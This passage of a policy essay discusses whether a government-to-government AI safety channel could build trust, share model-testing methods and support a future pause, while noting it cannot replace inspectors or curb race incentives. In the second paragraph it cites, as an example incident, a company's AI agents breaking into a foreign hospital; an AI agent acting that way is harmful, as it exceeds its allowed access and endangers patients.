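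The dialogue could also spread safety knowledge directly if the two sides exchange methods for testing models. In Gan's simulations, such sharing helped much more during a pause than in a full-speed race. Washington would have to withhold any tests that involve national secrets.

Regular contact may also change what each government expects of the other, which in an assurance game determines whether restraint is worthwhile. Statements of concern about AI do little to build trust, because a country that is behind has a reason to encourage the leader to slow down even if it isn't concerned. A government gives better evidence when it admits to an embarrassing incident, such as one of its own companies' agents breaking into a foreign hospital, because it accepts the embarrassment and shows that it can find out what its companies are doing.

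A later agreement to pause would need staff who know each other, shared definitions and a way to ask about suspicious activity. The channel could supply all of these. It could also make false alarms less dangerous, since a country wrongly suspected of cheating could use it to explain itself. But it couldn't replace inspectors. A government hiding an advance wouldn't report it, so the channel would barely change the chance of catching a cheater.

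The channel also does not reduce the reward for speed. A company that releases a better model a month early still gains customers, and a country that gets ahead still gains whatever military advantage the lead brings. When Bessent announced the pledge on military AI, he said the United States "must stay ahead", and on the same day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd). A government that believes this can answer every message within minutes and still spend no more time on safety than before.
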